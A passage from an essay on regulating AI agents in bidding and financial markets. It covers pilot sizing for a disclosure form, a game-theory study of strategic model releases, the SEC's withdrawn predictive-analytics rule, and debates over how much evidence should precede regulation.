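| Fall in misleading bids | Independent bids per group | Tenders per group (four bids each, correlation 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 199 | 65 |
| 10% to 5% | 435 | 142 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 906 | 295 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,319 | 754 |

A pilot needs more bids if checkers miss misleading ones, just as it does if the starting rate is low. If they miss half, true rates of 10% and 5% look like 5% and 2.5%, and the pilot needs more than twice as many bids to detect the difference. The agency should therefore check a few hundred old bids before it decides how large the pilot must be.

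Even a successful pilot would leave a lot of uncertainty about how much the form helps. If the pilot found that 10% of bids were misleading without the form and 5% with it, the plausible range for the improvement would run from about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Suppose 100 tenders attract 400 bids, a quarter of misleading bids win, and each such win costs the buyer $50,000. A five-point improvement would then prevent five bad awards and save $250,000, while a 1.5-point improvement would save $75,000. If the form costs each bidder $300 to complete, or $120,000 in total, it is worth requiring only if the improvement is closer to five points than to 1.5.

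The pilot could add a third group to test whether the money would be better spent enforcing existing law, for example by hiring an investigator and telling bidders about it. If enforcement cut the share of misleading bids to 7% and the form cut it to 5%, the pilot would need about 2,200 bids in each of those groups to detect the difference. A regulator may therefore have to choose between enforcement and the form mostly on cost.

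### The Poisoned Apple

An agency that enrolled 150 tenders a year would need almost two years to fill the two groups, and longer to see the goods delivered. By then, bidders would be using different agents. Some of those agents might exist to influence which rules the agency chooses.

*The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, each choose an AI model to bargain for them over how to divide a sum of money. Before they choose, a regulator sets the rules, including whether the models can exchange messages in ordinary language and how long they can bargain. The regulator works out which models the players would pick under each set of rules, then chooses the rules that lead to the most equal division. The payoffs come from a dataset of more than 580,000 decisions by 13 language models.

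In the paper's example, Alice and Bob start with four models, A to D. The regulator chooses the rules called Market 4, which give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50 and score a perfect 1.00 for fairness. Alice then releases a fifth model, E. If Market 4 stayed in place, she would use E, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator avoids this by switching to Market 8, where neither player wants to use E and fairness is 0.990. But Alice gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46 under Market 8. Alice gains from releasing E even though nobody uses it, because the regulator changed the rules to prevent its use.

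Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 cases in which a new model became available. In about a third of the cases where one player gained and the other lost, neither player used the new model. This shows that there is an incentive to release a model that goes unused, but not that companies act on it. The researchers added the models themselves, so no player planned a release. The regulator in the paper's example responds to a fairness difference of 0.014, which is probably too small to measure in a real market.

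The paper concludes that regulators need rules that adapt as technology changes, since leaving them unchanged after a release made the regulator's chosen measure worse in roughly 40% of cases. But Alice's trick works because the regulator adapts. A regulator who could ban E from Market 4 would keep the original, nearly equal division, but the model doesn't include that option. Waiting might not help, because Alice could use E in the meantime.

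The disclosure form could face a similar attack. Suppose Northway's supplier releases an agent that can run hundreds of trivial pump trials and list them all, making the five bad ones hard to find. The purchasing agency sees that the form could become unreadable and replaces it with a shorter one, which asks each bidder for its two most relevant trials. Northway can now hide its failures without using the new agent. Before changing a rule in response to a new technology, a regulator should therefore ask who released it and who would gain from the change. Here, limiting the form to trials above a minimum length would have been better.

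A rule based on this year's evidence needs a date for repeating the tests with newer agents. It will probably last longer if it covers false or missing facts in a bid, whatever tool the bidder used, than if it names a particular kind of model.

### The SEC's abandoned rule

US regulators have tried to write a rule of this kind on little evidence of harm. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, proposed in July 2023, would have required brokers and investment advisers to test any technology they use to predict or guide investors' behaviour for conflicts of interest. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise any conflict that put their interests ahead of the investor's; telling investors about it would not have been enough. In the *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, SEC chair Gary Gensler presented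 the rule as building on firms' existing duty not to put their own interests first.

US law already prohibited fraud and misleading statements in the sale of securities, and brokers had to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending an investment. The SEC argued that these rules left a gap. A trading app can use points, badges and push notifications to encourage frequent trading without recommending anything or saying anything false.

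The SEC estimated these costs for finding and removing conflicts:

| Type of firm | Number of firms | Initial cost per firm | Yearly cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tools, such as spreadsheets | 16,182 | $11,150 | $5,575 |
| Complex tools, such as machine learning | 1,798 | $156,100 | $78,050 |

The SEC separately estimated that written policies, descriptions of each tool and annual reviews would cost each firm nearly $36,000 a year. If the two estimates don't overlap, the rule would have cost about $870 million a year after the initial work. The SEC described the benefits only in words and said it lacked the information to quantify some of the effects, so nobody could tell whether the rule would save investors as much as it cost.

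Critics attacked this weakness. ADISA, a trade association, complained that the proposal contained almost no supporting data, and the law firm Ballard Spahr's *SEC Proposes Additional Conflict-of-Interest Rule* suggested that the problem it addressed might not exist. Two SEC commissioners also objected. Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, argued that existing law was sufficient, that the estimated hours looked too low, and that small firms would give up useful tools. Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Proposals re*, pointed out that the definition of covered technology was broad enough to include a calculator. He said that if existing rules missed some interactions, the SEC should have written a rule for those alone. This last objection is the most convincing, because a narrower rule would have cost less and been easier to evaluate.

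In June 2025 the SEC withdrew this proposal and 13 others. Its withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), says that any future rule would need a new proposal. Stinson's *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisers, Funds and Broker-Dealers* attributes the withdrawals to a change of priorities under a new chair, so they are not evidence that the technology was harmless.

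If the SEC had adopted just the record-keeping part of the proposal, it might have been better able to answer House Democrats' June 2026 questions about agentic trading. That part would have required firms to list their tools, keep their test results, and log every time someone altered, overrode or disabled a tool.

### Who should have to prove what

The usual argument for waiting is that a rule imposes definite costs for uncertain benefits. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the more a policy commits a government, the better the evidence of risk should be. Supporters of this view also want policy to speed up evidence gathering in the meantime, through incident reporting, tests before release and legal protection for outside researchers. They recommend agreeing in advance which findings should lead to which rules.

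*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong proof before regulating can stop that proof from being gathered. Companies hold most of the evidence and have reasons not to record it. If Northway logs every false claim its agent makes, a rival or a prosecutor could use the logs against it. Lawyers commonly warn companies against putting such risks in writing. A regulator who does not require logs until someone proves harm may therefore wait indefinitely.

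Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it can't show whether a particular request is reasonable. For example, the critics of the SEC's proposal had commercial interests, but the proposal did lack data.

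Companies can also mislead regulators with selective truths. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments on US AI policy, discusses "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of the material they submit. A company can do this without stating anything false, for example by sending 400 pages on the cost of a rule and nothing on the complaints it has received. A regulator could ask companies to submit every relevant study they have run, just as the utility should ask for every pump trial.

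Others fear that new rules will prevent useful trade. A rule that makes small deals too expensive to automate would eliminate the savings that Shahidi and colleagues expect from agents, and the loss would be hard to see because the deals would never happen. In 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*, the Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, welcomes the withdrawals and says that rules should not stifle access, innovation or product choice.

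People who support free markets may still want controls on agents. Mises Wire's *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies*, an opinion piece, argues that prices set by two machines no longer reveal what people value, and it calls for human approval of important deals. As a warning, it cites online advertising, where software buys from software and fraud is common. That example shows that automated buyers are easy to fool, but it doesn't establish the broader claim that they can't discover prices.

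### Cheap trials and permanent rules

Casper and colleagues suggest different standards for two types of rule. Substantive rules limit what companies can do with AI, and uncertainty can be a good reason to delay them. Process rules govern how companies do it, for example by requiring records, risk assessments or incident reports. Because these rules produce evidence, uncertainty is a reason to adopt them sooner.

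Process rules aren't always cheap. If the SEC's average cost for policies and reviews applied to a small firm that used only spreadsheets, the firm would have spent over six times as much each year on that paperwork as on finding and removing conflicts. A rule's cost and reversibility are therefore a better guide to how much proof a regulator needs than whether it is a process rule.

Suppose a safeguard has a 30% chance of working, and would save buyers $1 million a year if it did. If it costs $100,000 to try for a year, the expected saving is $300,000, so it is worth trying even though it will probably fail. If the safeguard instead needs a $5 million computer system that lasts ten years, building the system immediately would lose $2 million on average, since a 30% chance of saving $10 million is worth $3 million. Starting with a $300,000 pilot that reliably showed whether the safeguard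 worked would produce an average gain of $1.2 million, because the regulator would build the system only if the pilot succeeded.

| Possible requirement | Cost and reversibility | Reasonable evidence before requiring it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs and report incidents | Usually cheap, easy to drop | A plausible harm and an estimate of the paperwork |
| List every trial in a bid | Fairly cheap, easy to drop | Mock tenders first, then a randomised pilot while the rule is temporary |
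| Large deposits from all bidders | Expensive, and small firms that leave may not return | A pilot that also counts bidders and compares prices |
| Ban AI agents from a market | Loses all the benefits of agents, and firms may dismantle their systems | Measured harm in real deals, and proof that narrower rules and fraud enforcement have failed |

Delaying a safeguard to study it also costs money. If misleading bids cost public buyers $50 million a year and the safeguard would prevent half of that loss, waiting three years for a study would cost them $75 million. When the possible harm is that large, a regulator can immediately require the safeguard in a random half of tenders, which protects some buyers while the regulator gathers evidence.

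Even a cheap rule can do permanent damage. Once a bidder has published a trade secret in a trial report, repealing the rule won't make the information secret again, so a trial version should let bidders show sensitive results only to the checkers. A temporary rule can also become permanent because companies that sell compliance services have a reason to defend it. Lawmakers can prevent this by making the rule expire after three years unless the regulator publishes the pilot's results and renews the rule.
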